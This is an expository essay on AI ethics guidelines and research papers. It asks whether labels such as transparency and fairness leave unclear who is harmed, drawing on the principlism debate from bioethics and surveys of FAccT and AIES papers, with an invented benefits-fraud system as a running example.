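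Naming a type of harm doesn't identify who is harmed. In their discussion of solidarity, the rarest label, Jobin and colleagues cite one guideline that asks for respect for vulnerable people and groups. Guideline writers are no more exact about who should benefit from AI. Companies tend to mention their customers. Others name "everyone", "humanity", "society" or the planet, and the Montréal Declaration names "all sentient creatures". IBM's guide for designers tells them to align AI with the norms and values of "your user group", but for recruitment software that group is employers and leaves out the applicants.

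This vagueness matters in practice because most guidelines under this label at least imply that some damage is unavoidable. In that case, they recommend assessing and reducing the risks and making clear who is liable. Jobin and colleagues point out that the result of weighing risks against benefits depends on whose well-being counts and who does the weighing. A guideline that doesn't settle these questions leaves them to whoever deploys the system.

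### Conflicting readings of privacy

Writers often leave privacy undefined, although data protection law supplies a vocabulary that makes it look more precise than the other labels. Some treat it as a value and others as a right. Corrêa and colleagues recount that Fjeld and colleagues found two government-backed documents that differ on consent. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standardization mentions that AI can obtain more information about people than they consented to give. Corrêa and colleagues take this to mean that breaching informed consent would not undermine privacy. An Indian discussion paper on national AI strategy argues that the population needs to become much more aware of data collection for its consent to be effective.

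The Chinese remark could also be a warning, so the two documents may differ less than they seem to. But if the first reading is correct, a person whose data a company uses without consent has suffered a violation under one document but not the other.

Writers agree more about methods. They suggest technical measures such as collecting less data and controlling access to it, along with more research and new or adapted laws. Corrêa and colleagues found that only a few documents define what good privacy criteria are, and cite the British data protection regulator's paper on big data as one example.

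Some remedies for one harm conflict with remedies for another. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, for instance, but giving people more control over their data lets them refuse to contribute it. Jobin and colleagues found the guidelines unclear on how to resolve such conflicts.

### What kind of documents they are

Corrêa and colleagues sorted their 200 documents by what they contain. A normative document sets out principles or recommendations, a descriptive one defines AI, and a practical one supplies a tool, such as a self-assessment survey or an algorithm that reduces bias in a model. The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

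| Classification | Share of 200 documents |
|---|---|
| **Content (can overlap)** | |
| Normative | 96% |
| Descriptive | 55.5% |
| Practical | 2% |
| **Form of regulation (exclusive)** | |
| Recommendation only | 56% |
| Self-regulation or voluntary commitment | 24% |
| Regulation by a government | 20% |
| **Legal strength (can overlap)** | |
| Non-binding guidelines | 98% |
| Binding rules | 4.5% |

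The 111 documents classed as "descriptive" explain what they mean by AI, but the label doesn't indicate whether they describe harm. Only four documents come with a tool for putting their principles into effect. Some of the other 196 may still be specific about harm, since a writer can name the victim, the injury and the person responsible without supplying software. A document can also include a debiasing algorithm without naming any of the three.

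Nine of the 200 documents propose binding rules. All nine come from governments, and they make up 18.7 percent of the 48 government documents. Six of the nine are from Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Non-binding guidelines appear in 91.6 percent of the government documents, so the lack of legal force isn't just a result of how many documents come from companies and charities, which can't make law.

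*Politics by Automatic Means* (2022), a critique of AI ethics at work, gives similar figures for an inventory that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch maintains: 8 binding agreements, 44 voluntary commitments and 115 recommendations, which makes 4.8 percent binding. This is weak confirmation because Corrêa and colleagues used the same inventory as one of their two main sources. For their own sorting, one team member reviewed all 200 documents and the rest of the team was consulted in doubtful cases. Relying on one reviewer helps consistency but leaves no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed.

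### Which problems get onto the page

Greene and colleagues studied a much smaller set of texts, seven prominent value statements from December 2015 to May 2018, including those of OpenAI, the Partnership on AI (an industry-led body) and FATML. They looked at what each statement presents as the problem and who gets to solve it. They used frame analysis, which covers what a text leaves out as well as what it contains.

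Greene and colleagues found that the statements treat AI ethics mainly as a job for technical experts, and secondarily for lawyers. The Partnership on AI distinguishes between engaging experts and "other stakeholders", a group that runs from individual users to large corporations. Greene and colleagues summarize the distinction as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." Guideline writers in general seldom report consulting ordinary citizens, so readers often can't tell whether the people affected had any say in what counts as a harm.

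The statements also call for scrutiny of design but not of business decisions. The Montréal Declaration's section on justice, for example, raises the concentration of power and wealth in a few AI companies, but the principle that follows is about developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination. The Center for Humane Technology, founded by former technology insiders, criticizes products that capture people's attention, but most of its proposals concern design features, many of which Facebook and Google had already adopted.

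If business decisions are not open to discussion, the remaining option is to build better systems. Axon, which sells equipment to American police forces, set up an ethics board and made clear that the board could not veto the company's plans. One of the few exceptions is the Partnership on AI, which opposes technologies that would violate international conventions or human rights. Another is the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 statement on discrimination in machine learning, which says that where the risk is too high or impossible to mitigate, "the private sector should consider not deploying" a system.

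This is the best evidence so far of how guidelines could direct attention away from a harm. If the writers consider only badly designed systems, their guidelines leave out injuries from a well-designed system that should never have been sold. But seven statements chosen for their prominence can't represent the rest, and the reading depends heavily on interpretation. One author did the initial coding and the other two reviewed it.

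Greene and colleagues' study also doesn't establish why the statements look like this. They had no access to the decisions about whom to invite, and they present their account of why critical researchers were left out as speculation. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, a literature review, makes the general point that there is no robust method for going beyond the texts to confirm claims about the political motives behind guidelines. Self-interest would explain why companies prefer to discuss design, but so would the fact that engineers wrote much of the material and design is what they know.

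### Two passages compared

The Toronto Declaration is also the clearest counterexample to the complaint that guidelines never give specifics. Below, it and ARCC's definition of transparency are scored on the four questions that distinguish thin from detailed treatment.

| Question | ARCC on transparency | Toronto Declaration on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | No answer | Marginalised groups |
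| What is the harm? | No answer | Discrimination, defined at length from international law |
| By what route? | No answer | In part: through the collection and processing of data, from design to use |
| Who must act? | No answer | Companies, developers, buyers and regulators |

Under ARCC, Tencent's framework, AI systems should be "understandable and explainable", and users should know a system's purpose, function, limitation and impact. "Impact" is the closest the passage comes to mentioning harm. The comparison is a little unfair, since a transparency clause is about information and the framework's other principles might deal with injuries. Still, the passage shows that a guideline can add a good deal of detail about what to disclose without saying more about who might be hurt.

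The Toronto Declaration has weaknesses too. "Should consider" is a mild instruction for a company whose product may violate people's rights, and Greene and colleagues note that the declaration assumes somebody will collect the data. But it uses human rights law to define both harms and remedies, and it says that those who develop or buy machine learning systems should learn that law or employ people who know it. Corrêa and colleagues found that most other documents only mention discrimination and leave it open to interpretation.

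The declaration was probably easier to write in detail because it is about one kind of harm and its drafters came largely from human rights organisations, such as Amnesty International and Access Now, which had an existing body of law to draw on. The British regulator's paper on big data had the same advantages. Both documents give detail under labels where other writers give almost none, which is some evidence against the idea that the labels themselves prevent people from being specific.

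A short statement may also be a first step. Some of the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed have no more than 500 words, too few to describe every injury and assign every duty. FATML's principles are brief, but each of the five comes with steps to take and questions to answer in a social impact statement for a particular algorithm. The developers of a parole tool and a music app would name different victims in their statements. To find out whether other issuers intended something similar, one could check what procedures, if any, they wrote after publishing their guidelines. Fjeld and colleagues recommended a related check on how the documents relate to later decisions by courts, parliaments and administrative bodies in the same countries.

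## The dispute over ethics by principles

Medical ethicists argued about short lists of principles decades before the first AI guidelines, and the AI dispute reuses many of their arguments. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) around four principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* lists them as autonomy (directing one's own life), justice (giving each person their due), beneficence and nonmaleficence.

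Beauchamp was a utilitarian, who judged moral rules by their consequences, and Childress was a Christian who based ethics on duties, but they could still agree on the four principles. Much of the appeal was that people could use the principles without sharing a moral theory, since the staff of a hospital are unlikely to agree on one. Mittelstadt notes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that the EU's expert group on AI later proposed four similar principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

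### Clouser and Gert's objection

The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in their 1990 article "A Critique of Principlism", as the name of a mistake. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, follows their criticism through to the later version they wrote with Charles Culver. Its core can be set out like this:

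1. A principle guides action only if it helps people decide when they don't already know what to do.
2. To do that, it needs something behind it that people can consult when the principle is unclear or clashes with another. Behind Mill's principle of utility, for example, there is utilitarian theory.
3. No single theory lies behind the four principles. They take autonomy from Kant, the concern with consequences from Mill, justice from Rawls and nonmaleficence from Gert, and these theories are incompatible.
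4. Nothing else in Beauchamp and Childress's framework fixes what the principles require or settles conflicts between them impartially.
5. So the principles don't guide action. They are chapter headings that remind people what to think about.

Clouser and Gert write that the principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed". Nobody needs the principle of nonmaleficence to know that a surgeon shouldn't operate drunk. When a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, autonomy and beneficence conflict, and the principles don't settle which should take priority.

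The weak point in this argument is its reliance on theories. Utilitarians disagree among themselves, and Norman Daniels, who based his work on health care on Rawls's theory of justice, eventually admitted that philosophical theory is too coarse for actual policy. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin sat on the US commission that drew up rules for research on human subjects. He found that members agreed fairly easily on difficult cases but disagreed thoroughly about theory. So the lack of a theory can't be the whole problem. But Toulmin's experience doesn't offer much support for principles either, because he was left wondering what the members had achieved by appealing to them.

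Gert and his colleagues also complain that principlism blurs the difference between what morality requires and what it only encourages. In Gert's own system, moral rules prohibit causing harm, as "do not kill" does. Everyone can obey them all the time, and anyone who breaks them is liable to punishment. Moral ideals encourage people to do good. "AI should benefit humanity" is an ideal in this sense, and it would be hard to show that anyone had breached it. Gert's system gave medical ethicists a harm-based alternative to the four principles, which are built around values, long before critics asked for one in AI.

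Starting from harm does not settle whose job it is to prevent it. Annoni thinks Gert and his colleagues are right that principlism lacks a foundation, but wrong to think that rules binding on everyone are enough for medicine, because doctors also have duties that come with their role. The same is true of software, where a ban on causing destitution applies to everybody but someone still has to decide which official checks the computer's output.

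### Specification and balancing

Beauchamp and Childress accept that their principles are too abstract to use as they stand. Their remedy is specification, a method they took from a 1990 article by the philosopher Henry Richardson. Specification narrows a principle by stating who must do what, for whom and in which circumstances. If the narrower duties still conflict, people then balance them by weighing the reasons on each side.

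Gert and his colleagues grant that some refinement of principles is inevitable. But they object that every hospital or profession will specify the principles differently, so nobody can know what "respect for autonomy" requires at a given place and time. They add that no procedure separates good specifications from bad ones, which lets people choose whichever specification supports the conclusion they wanted.

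An invented case can test both the remedy and the objection. A benefits agency buys a system that flags possibly fraudulent claims, and the agency's guideline says the system must be transparent. The drafters specify this requirement in four steps.

| Step | Text | What the drafters decided |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The system must be transparent. | |
| 1 | The agency must explain how the system flags claims. | The agency owes the explanation, and the vendor doesn't |
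| 2 | It must give each flagged claimant the reasons for the flag. | Claimants' need to defend themselves outweighs the risk of tipping off fraudsters |
| 3 | It must do so before cutting any payment, because a wrongly flagged claimant may be unable to pay for rent or food. | This loss is the injury to guard against |
| 4 | The caseworker must send the reasons 14 days before any cut, and payments continue meanwhile. If the claimant has irregular earnings, which the system often misreads, the caseworker must first check wage records. The head of the agency answers for breaches. | How much public money to risk for innocent claimants, and who takes the blame |

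By the fourth step, the text names the claimants at risk, the harm, the duty and who has it. This guides action, so Clouser and Gert's conclusion doesn't hold for a specified principle. But hardly any of this content came from the word "transparency". The drafters learned about irregular earnings from complaints or error records, and could not have learned about them by reflecting on openness. Choosing claimants as the audience was a moral judgement. The rule that payments continue isn't about transparency, since an agency could explain a flag perfectly and still stop the payments. The drafters wanted to keep people from going hungry, and put the rule under "transparency" because that was the heading they had.

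A second team could start from the same sentence and require the vendor to publish its source code, an accredited auditor to review it every year and the chief technology officer to sign the report. These requirements are equally detailed but leave out the claimants. Both teams specified "transparency", in different ways, which is what Gert and his colleagues warned about.

Balancing principles also requires a judgement that the principles don't supply. Suppose the system flags 1,000 claimants, of whom 700 are guilty and 300 innocent, and each receives £100 a week. Paying everyone during the 14-day notice period costs the agency £200 for each guilty claimant, a total of £140,000 that it never recovers. Cutting payments at once leaves the innocent claimants £60,000 short in total until the agency pays them back. The notice period is worth it only if leaving an innocent claimant £200 short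 is at least about 2.3 times (140/60) as bad as losing £200 of public money. That is quite plausible for a household with no savings, but the figure has to come from a view about how bad poverty is. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues more generally that specifying and balancing principles both appeal to human goods and evils, and that principlism has no theory of these.

In later editions, Beauchamp and Childress answer the charge that anything goes with reflective equilibrium. In this method, which comes from Rawls, people adjust their principles to fit their considered judgements about cases, and then reconsider the cases in light of the principles. Anyone who hears of a family evicted because of a false flag will probably see that the second team's source-code rule is inadequate. This is a decent answer, but it works only for cases that somebody raises, and the rule will look coherent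 if nobody has heard about the family.

Abandoning principles wouldn't remove that difficulty, because an ethics without labels can overlook the same people. Casuists reason from case to case, and critics have objected that someone must first decide what counts as a case. Critics have also argued that the medical profession's interests and a male outlook shaped which cases casuists considered.

Specification also has limits. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) examines them in light of the uncodifiability thesis, the view that no set of rules can capture everything morality requires. If the thesis is right, even a fifth or sixth step of specification would leave out some claimant whose circumstances the drafters hadn't foreseen. That is a reason to keep a human review, but it hardly justifies leaving "transparent" unspecified.

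### Why medicine may be a poor model

Mittelstadt argues that principles worked in medicine, to the extent they did, because of the conditions in which doctors work. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have fiduciary duties, which oblige them to act in the patient's interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. The employees of a company that sells the fraud system have duties to its shareholders but no comparable relationship with the claimants.

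Medicine also has a long record of failures to learn from. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 dealt only with professional conduct, and the profession's standards did not address patient autonomy until much later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the US rules of the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. They may never find out how a design choice affected people, and Mittelstadt cites evidence that distance from potential victims makes unethical professional behaviour more likely.

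The two remaining differences concern methods and enforcement. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents that turn general commitments into daily practice, and malpractice law for when this fails. The computing societies IEEE and ACM can expel members, but those members can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and built it into its culture.

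Mittelstadt argues that drafters make a new moral decision at each step from principle to requirement, so each step needs its own defence. Many guidelines endorse transparency, but that does not support the 14-day rule or the source-code rule. He concludes that the apparent consensus hides political disagreement over words such as "fairness".

Part of the contrast between medicine and AI development is out of date, because the EU's AI Act now puts legal duties on some developers. Mittelstadt also allowed that the principled approach would deserve credit if it led to a unified framework with clear duties to the people affected. Medicine has financial pressures that complicate the comparison, since hospitals have budgets and drug companies have shareholders. He answers that strict regulation stops them from putting profit before patients, which makes regulation the most important difference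 between the two fields.

Seger (2022) defends principles by arguing that they shape a profession's culture as well as its rules. Critics such as Clouser, Gert and Mittelstadt treat principles as a starting point for rules and find them a poor one. Medical students repeat "do no harm" because it becomes part of how they see their job, not because it is informative. A doctor who has absorbed respect for autonomy will take more trouble over informed consent than one who thinks "doctor knows best". Rules can't cover every situation, and people follow them more willingly when they believe in them, so Seger wants principles alongside binding rules.

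The meta-analysis partly supports this, because codes did work where they were part of the culture, but it doesn't show that principles create that culture. The US Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, five years before Beauchamp and Childress's book, so scandal and law may have done more to change medicine than the four principles did. And if principles shape what professionals notice, as Seger argues, a list that never mentions claimants could lead professionals to overlook them.

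### Conflicts between and within principles

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues argue that the field should focus on tensions, which they define as conflicts between important values or goals where it seems necessary to give up one to realise the other. For instance, a committee of the British House of Lords declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues reply that some programs diagnose illness more accurately than doctors but can't necessarily provide such an explanation. Patients might reasonably prefer the more accurate diagnosis.

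Some tensions between values are strict trade-offs, but others depend on current technology or institutions, and research might remove them. When Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London on detecting acute kidney injury early, that aim conflicted with protecting patients' records. Better privacy methods could reduce such conflicts, but a list that only names values gives nobody a reason to look for those methods.

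Whittlestone and colleagues also argue that principles gain wide support by being vague. Almost everyone can accept "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to very little. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold a company to, so it applies to one sector and has many opponents. A review that ranks principles by how many documents share them will therefore tend to put the least committal wording at the top. The search for agreement would lead documents to say little about harm even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

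Conflicts also arise inside a single principle. Lundgren (2023), who defends guidelines, points out that when a trait is more common in one group than another and no system can detect it perfectly, sensible measures of fairness can't all hold at once. The fraud system shows how. Let $p$ be the share of a group that commits fraud, $t$ the share of fraudsters the system catches, and $v$ the share of flagged people who are guilty. The share of innocent people it flags is then

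$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

Suppose one group of 1,000 claimants includes 100 fraudsters and another group of 1,000 includes 20, and $t$ and $v$ are both 70 percent for each group. A flagged person is then equally likely to be a fraudster in either group. But the system wrongly flags 30 of the 900 innocent people in the first group (3.3 percent) and 6 of the 980 in the second (0.6 percent). An innocent person in the first group is therefore more than five times as likely to face an investigation.

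Lundgren concludes that "fairness" is justifiably vague because the right measure varies with the context. Instead of setting one measure, guidelines can require developers to choose one and disclose their choice. One set of guidelines he discusses does this for explainability and performance, and adds that explanations may matter more in policing than in health care. He thinks disclosure also lets end-users decide whether they want the product, though he admits this works less well when products are similar. It doesn't work at all for a benefits claimant, who isn't the customer and can't take her claim to another agency.

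A focus on tensions also misses harms that nobody has noticed, since a harm can be weighed against a benefit only after someone notices it. Whittlestone and colleagues see a need for better evidence about how AI affects people's lives, and the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, which presents a related report, calls for research on groups that might be disadvantaged or underrepresented. That research is more likely to reveal a neglected harm than any analysis of the principles.

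### Munn's attack and Lundgren's defence

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) goes much further and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He argues that they are meaningless because the words fit almost any policy. Oil and gas companies, for example, promote their use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. The computing behind AI also adds to carbon emissions, which harm some of the sentient creatures that the Montréal Declaration wants AI to benefit.

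Munn calls the principles "isolated" because they sit in an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics. When researchers interviewed people at five companies developing AI, all of them said that ethics was important but that their development work didn't take it into account. He calls the principles "toothless" because they carry no penalties. In 2019 Google announced an outside council that would review its AI projects against its principles but had no power to stop a project. Munn also cites an experiment in which researchers told software developers and students to consider the ACM's code of ethics. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group.

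Lundgren accuses Munn of picking bad examples. He points to a set of guidelines that adds more than 70 requirements to its seven principles. These include clearly describing who is responsible for information security and privacy, and involving affected workers before an organisation uses a system on them. He thinks the guidelines are not at fault for lacking penalties, because legislators can supply enforcement separately. Companies can also certify themselves, as they do for the CE mark on products sold in Europe.

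Lundgren is right that one good guideline refutes the claim that guidelines must be empty. But he also answers Munn's call for more transparency by noting how many guidelines already include the principle. This shows only that the label is common, and Munn's complaint is that common labels change nothing. Some of the detailed requirements are also vague. For example, "a low tolerance threshold for unethical behaviors" identifies neither a victim nor an injury. Lundgren concedes that guidelines alone won't repair an unethical company.

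Munn's most important claim for the question of neglect is that principles do damage by using up money and expertise. In a "zero-sum world", he writes, work on ethics frameworks takes resources from better projects. If so, the labels help cause the neglect of harms. But he argues from scarcity, without budgets or staffing figures, and his own examples make the claim doubtful. He praises Timnit Gebru and her colleagues for testing facial analysis on people of different genders and skin types, and for proposing datasheets that document where training data came from. They did this work in the same years that the guidelines multiplied. It's also far from obvious that a ministry official who wasn't drafting principles would have been auditing software.

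### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing", after "greenwashing", when organisations publish principles to look responsible without changing what they do. Mittelstadt observes that developers give up nothing by signing a code with no enforceable obligations, and can improve their reputation immediately. Such codes also give politicians a reason to delay regulation. Munn adds that companies can define "justice" to suit a product they have already designed, so they don't even need to look for a convenient framework.

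Seger agrees that ethics washing is a serious danger and argues that this is why principles need explicit regulation alongside them. Lundgren replies that guidelines with audit and disclosure requirements make false claims easier to expose. That depends on whether anyone outside the company can carry out the audit and publish the result.

Proving the charge in a particular case would take a lot of evidence. A critic would have to show that a company's conduct departs from its statement and, for the political part, that officials held back because of the statement. Vague wording isn't enough, since a sincere committee seeking agreement would write the same sentences. The EU published ethics guidelines in 2019 and later passed the AI Act, which is evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that principles prevent regulation altogether.

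Even a proven case of a company using ethical language to distract from an injury is weaker evidence of neglected harm than it seems, because journalists and researchers may have documented the injury thoroughly. The company would then have misled the public about itself without the harm having been neglected.

### Abstraction

Selbst and colleagues (2019) make a related argument about computer scientists. Abstraction, which means leaving out detail so that a solution works in many places, is basic to their craft. When they apply it to fairness, they tend to leave out the social setting that makes a decision fair or unfair. Selbst and colleagues describe five traps, which the fraud system can illustrate:

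- **Framing:** the developers test the model's flags and ignore what caseworkers do with them.
- **Portability:** the agency reuses a tool that a bank built to catch credit-card fraud.
- **Formalism:** the developers treat one statistical measure as the whole meaning of fairness.
- **Ripple effects:** nobody expects that caseworkers will stop checking claims themselves, or that frightened people will stop applying.
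- **Solutionism:** nobody asks whether a clearer application form would do more good than software.

In each case, the person who gets hurt is overlooked. Birhane and colleagues, who build on this work, suggest how that could lead to lasting neglect. "Debiasing" a dataset may create the illusion that the problem is solved, and so discourage work on its social causes. This hypothesis is more precise than most versions of the concealment claim, because researchers could check whether funding or research on a problem falls after a technical fix appears.

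Abstraction has defenders, and even Birhane and colleagues grant that it can bring out important features and patterns. Nobody could write a separate rule for every claimant. It is more practical to control how people get from the abstract to the concrete. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, propose a method for defence and other high-risk fields. An independent board with members from several interested groups interprets the principles. It chooses the level of detail for describing an AI system's life cycle, derives requirements for each stage from the principles, and sets criteria for balancing them.

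This takes the decisions away from the developers, which partly addresses Mittelstadt's worry about leaving them to specify principles as they see fit, but the board may still not think of the right people. In the benefits case, a board of auditors and engineers might well choose the source-code rule without asking about the rent, which claimants would probably raise if they were on the board.

### From permission to cause

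The two versions of the fraud rule are enough, with no survey, to prove that a team can satisfy "transparency" in detail without mentioning a single claimant. The label doesn't require such thin treatment, though, because the 14-day rule also falls under it.

Whether labels cause neglect depends on how people use them, and philosophers' claims about that are predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McMillan has complained that newcomers to bioethics file each problem under one of the four principles, declare that autonomy wins, and stop thinking. The bioethicist John Harris considers the principles a useful checklist for beginners and inexperienced committees, but expects sterile uniformity if the whole field follows them. Either could be right about AI, but a checklist could just as well remind a hurried engineer of people she would otherwise have forgotten.

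An experiment like the one on the ACM code could help settle this dispute. Researchers would give several teams the same fraud system. Some teams would also get a list of principles, some would get records of past injuries, and the rest would get no extra material. The researchers would then compare which harms each team found. If the teams with principles missed injuries that the teams without extra material caught, that would be direct evidence that labels can lead people to overlook harm.

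## Who is named as harmed in AI ethics research papers

A 500-word guideline has little room to say who is harmed. Researchers have several thousand words and usually need to explain why their problem matters, so lack of space is a poor excuse for not saying who is harmed. Two annual conferences specialise in this research: the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which is named after three of the common labels, and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

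Birhane and colleagues collected all 535 papers that the two conferences published from 2018 to 2021 and analysed 526 of them. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion, and scored the paper on three scales. The concreteness scale classes a paper as either concrete, if it grounds ethical questions in an existing technology, specific people or a particular setting, or abstract, if it discusses them without that context, for example through universal principles, thought experiments or a mathematical formulation. The disparity scale measures how far the paper addresses disparate impact, meaning effects that fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The explicitness scale records whether the paper names those groups.

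Fifty-two percent of the papers were concrete. The other two scales gave these results:

| Disparity score | What the authors do | Share of papers | Share of these that name a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Make disparate impact their main subject | about 12% together with "inadequate" | 89% |
| Medium | Discuss it substantially, but as a secondary subject | 17% | 76% |
| Weak | Mention it, perhaps in passing | 31% | 38% |
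| Agnostic | Don't mention it | 40% | not scored |
| Inadequate | Treat it naively or in a way that works against equity | see "strong" | not scored |

Based on the coders' labels, between roughly a quarter and just over a third of the papers name a group that AI harms disproportionately. This range comes from multiplying out the shares and adding the results for weak papers that name a group (about 12 percent of all the papers), medium ones (13 percent) and strong ones (at most 11 percent). Race and gender were by far the most common ways of identifying these groups.

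The share of agnostic papers fell steeply over the four years:

| Year | AIES | FAccT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 70% | 12% | 61% |
| 2019 | 61% | 32% | 50% |
| 2020 | 39% | 28% | 34% |
| 2021 | 34% | 22% | 29% |

Meanwhile, the combined share of medium and strong papers rose from 12 percent in 2018 to 37 percent in 2021. Most of the change happened at AIES. FAccT's 12 percent in 2018 represents only two papers, so its apparent rise after that is weak evidence of a trend. FAccT also grew faster than AIES, but if the mix of conferences had stayed as it was in 2018, the 2021 figure would still have been about 32 percent. Four years is a short period, but researchers working under these principle labels paid more attention to who is affected.

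### How far to trust the scores

The coders agreed almost perfectly, so the scores don't depend on one person's judgment, but they do depend on which sections the coders read. A researcher who tests a hiring model on Black and white applicants may describe those applicants only in the section on experiments, which the coders skipped. The true share of papers that name a group is therefore probably higher than the coders found. Leaving groups out of the introduction is still informative, because authors use the introduction to explain why their work matters.

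The disparity scale also measures something narrower than harm. A chatbot that gives everyone the same dangerous medical advice harms people without any disparate impact. The codebook defines a weak paper as one that mentions disparate impact and an agnostic paper as one that mentions no impact on anyone, so a paper about this chatbot fits neither definition. Elsewhere, Birhane and colleagues describe the agnostic papers as those that don't mention disparate impact, which suggests that they would have counted the chatbot paper as agnostic. If so, some of the 40 percent of papers rated agnostic may discuss harm at length.

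One paper on China's Social Credit System examined what the system treats as good and bad behaviour, and how it connects moral conduct with material reward. The coders found the paper compelling but couldn't fit it into their coding scheme, which they considered a fault in the scheme.

Birhane and colleagues also favour critical work in AI ethics, which examines power and historical oppression, over philosophical and computational work. They argue that it has the most to offer people at the margins. The preference is clearest in the "inadequate" category, which they added partway through. One paper in it came from a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office that predicted who was likely to be arrested again, so that social services could be prepared for them. Birhane and colleagues credit it with a healthy discussion of equity, but fault it for barely considering the arrested person's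 side of the encounter. Another paper modelled the effects of affirmative action on college admissions, and its authors stated that they did not try to correct for historical forces. Both papers may be incomplete, but they are about identifiable people, so "inadequate" partly reflects a disagreement over what an ethics paper should contain. The category is too small to affect the totals much.

### When authors can leave the victims out

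Nearly half of the papers were abstract, which isn't a fault in itself. Birhane and colleagues question whether universal principles are useful or suitable in AI ethics, but they recognise the limits of sorting every paper into one of two categories. A researcher who proves a theorem and then applies it in one hospital has done both kinds of work.

Some abstract results are useful because they apply to everyone. For example, certain measures of fairness conflict whenever a trait is more common in one group than in another. The proof holds for any two groups, so naming particular ones would add nothing. A court or bank can use the proof to question a vendor's promise to satisfy all the measures at once. Hypothetical cases are also useful because they let researchers study a harm before anyone has suffered it.

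Abstract work goes wrong when its conclusion depends on details the authors omitted. Equal error rates in a loan model don't establish that a bank treats its applicants fairly, because fairness also depends on what the bank does with the scores. A reasonable rule is that authors should describe the victims unless the conclusion would still hold for a different group or institution.

### Papers that reuse the COMPAS records

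Birhane and colleagues' case study of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is well suited to this test. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS for racial bias and released the data. The investigation became one of the most cited works in the two conferences' papers.

Birhane and colleagues found that many authors barely engaged with ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, either mentioning it briefly or using its records to try out a method. Taskesen and colleagues, for example, proposed a statistical test of fairness and demonstrated it on the data. Authors often didn't ask how the dataset came about, or whether a better algorithm would leave marginalised groups worse off overall. Most also didn't ask what "reoffending" means where police regard some people as more likely to be criminals than others.

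Measuring re-offending by arrests can change the result. Suppose 20 percent of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, but the police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The records will show re-arrest rates of 10 and 5 percent. An algorithm that predicts re-arrest perfectly will flag twice the share of people in the first neighbourhood as dangerous, and a researcher who checks its predictions against the records will find no errors. The extra people it flags may then spend longer in jail because of where the police patrol.

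Some authors did address this. Fogliato and colleagues studied racial bias in the arrest data that such tools may use, including how police respond to crime in segregated areas. Krafft and colleagues designed a toolkit for auditing AI with help from community organisers and people who had experienced marginalisation.

Whether Taskesen and colleagues needed to do the same depends on what they conclude. The history of policing matters a great deal if readers are supposed to learn whether COMPAS is fair, but not if the paper only shows that the test runs on real data. Birhane and colleagues don't count how many of the COMPAS papers are of each kind, so their argument relies on "many" and "most".

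They add that the fixation on improving such algorithms keeps questions such as how convicted people can return to society out of the field. This is close to the claim that labels conceal harm, since a researcher can work on "fairness" for years without encountering that question. But criminologists study the return from prison under other names, so research as a whole doesn't neglect it.

The case also shows a limit of the explicitness scale, which covers only who is harmed, not what the injury is, how it happens or who must prevent it. An author who compares error rates for Black and white defendants has named a group and could count as explicit without mentioning detention, a lost job or the official who relied on the score.

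### Whose records researchers use

In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022. They found 128 that used data about people whose country they could identify. Of these 128 papers, 84 percent used data only about people from Western countries, which have less than 12 percent of the world's population, and 63 percent used data only about people from the United States.

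Ninety of the 128 papers used only existing datasets. The most common were Adult Income, which is based on a US national survey (23 papers), COMPAS (21) and a set of German credit records (13). The German set covers 1,000 people and dates from 1994, so a method's success on it may be weak evidence that the method would work for a lender in Lagos.

Septiandri and colleagues also report that 93.6 percent of all participants were American, but they counted the people in a dataset again each time a paper used it, so the 1,000 Germans in one dataset became 13,000. The 84 percent figure is more reliable because it counts each paper once. But it describes the people in the data, who aren't necessarily the people an author considers harmed. The analysis would have excluded a paper about a problem in India that used no data from people there.

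Researchers who collected their own data, for instance through interviews, drew slightly less on Western countries, but with 35 such papers the difference could be chance. Principle labels aren't needed to explain the reliance on Western countries, since ready-made data is cheap and the best-known datasets are American and German.

### What FAccT's own members think is missing

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) coded the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic. Sixty-nine percent dealt with fairness, 26 percent with transparency and 26 percent with accountability. Most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes for different groups, and few examined whether procedures were fair. Work on accountability concentrated on self-governance, such as technical auditing tools and industry standards. It largely omitted regulation and enforcement, so someone injured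 by a company that ignores the standards would learn little from it about who could stop the company.

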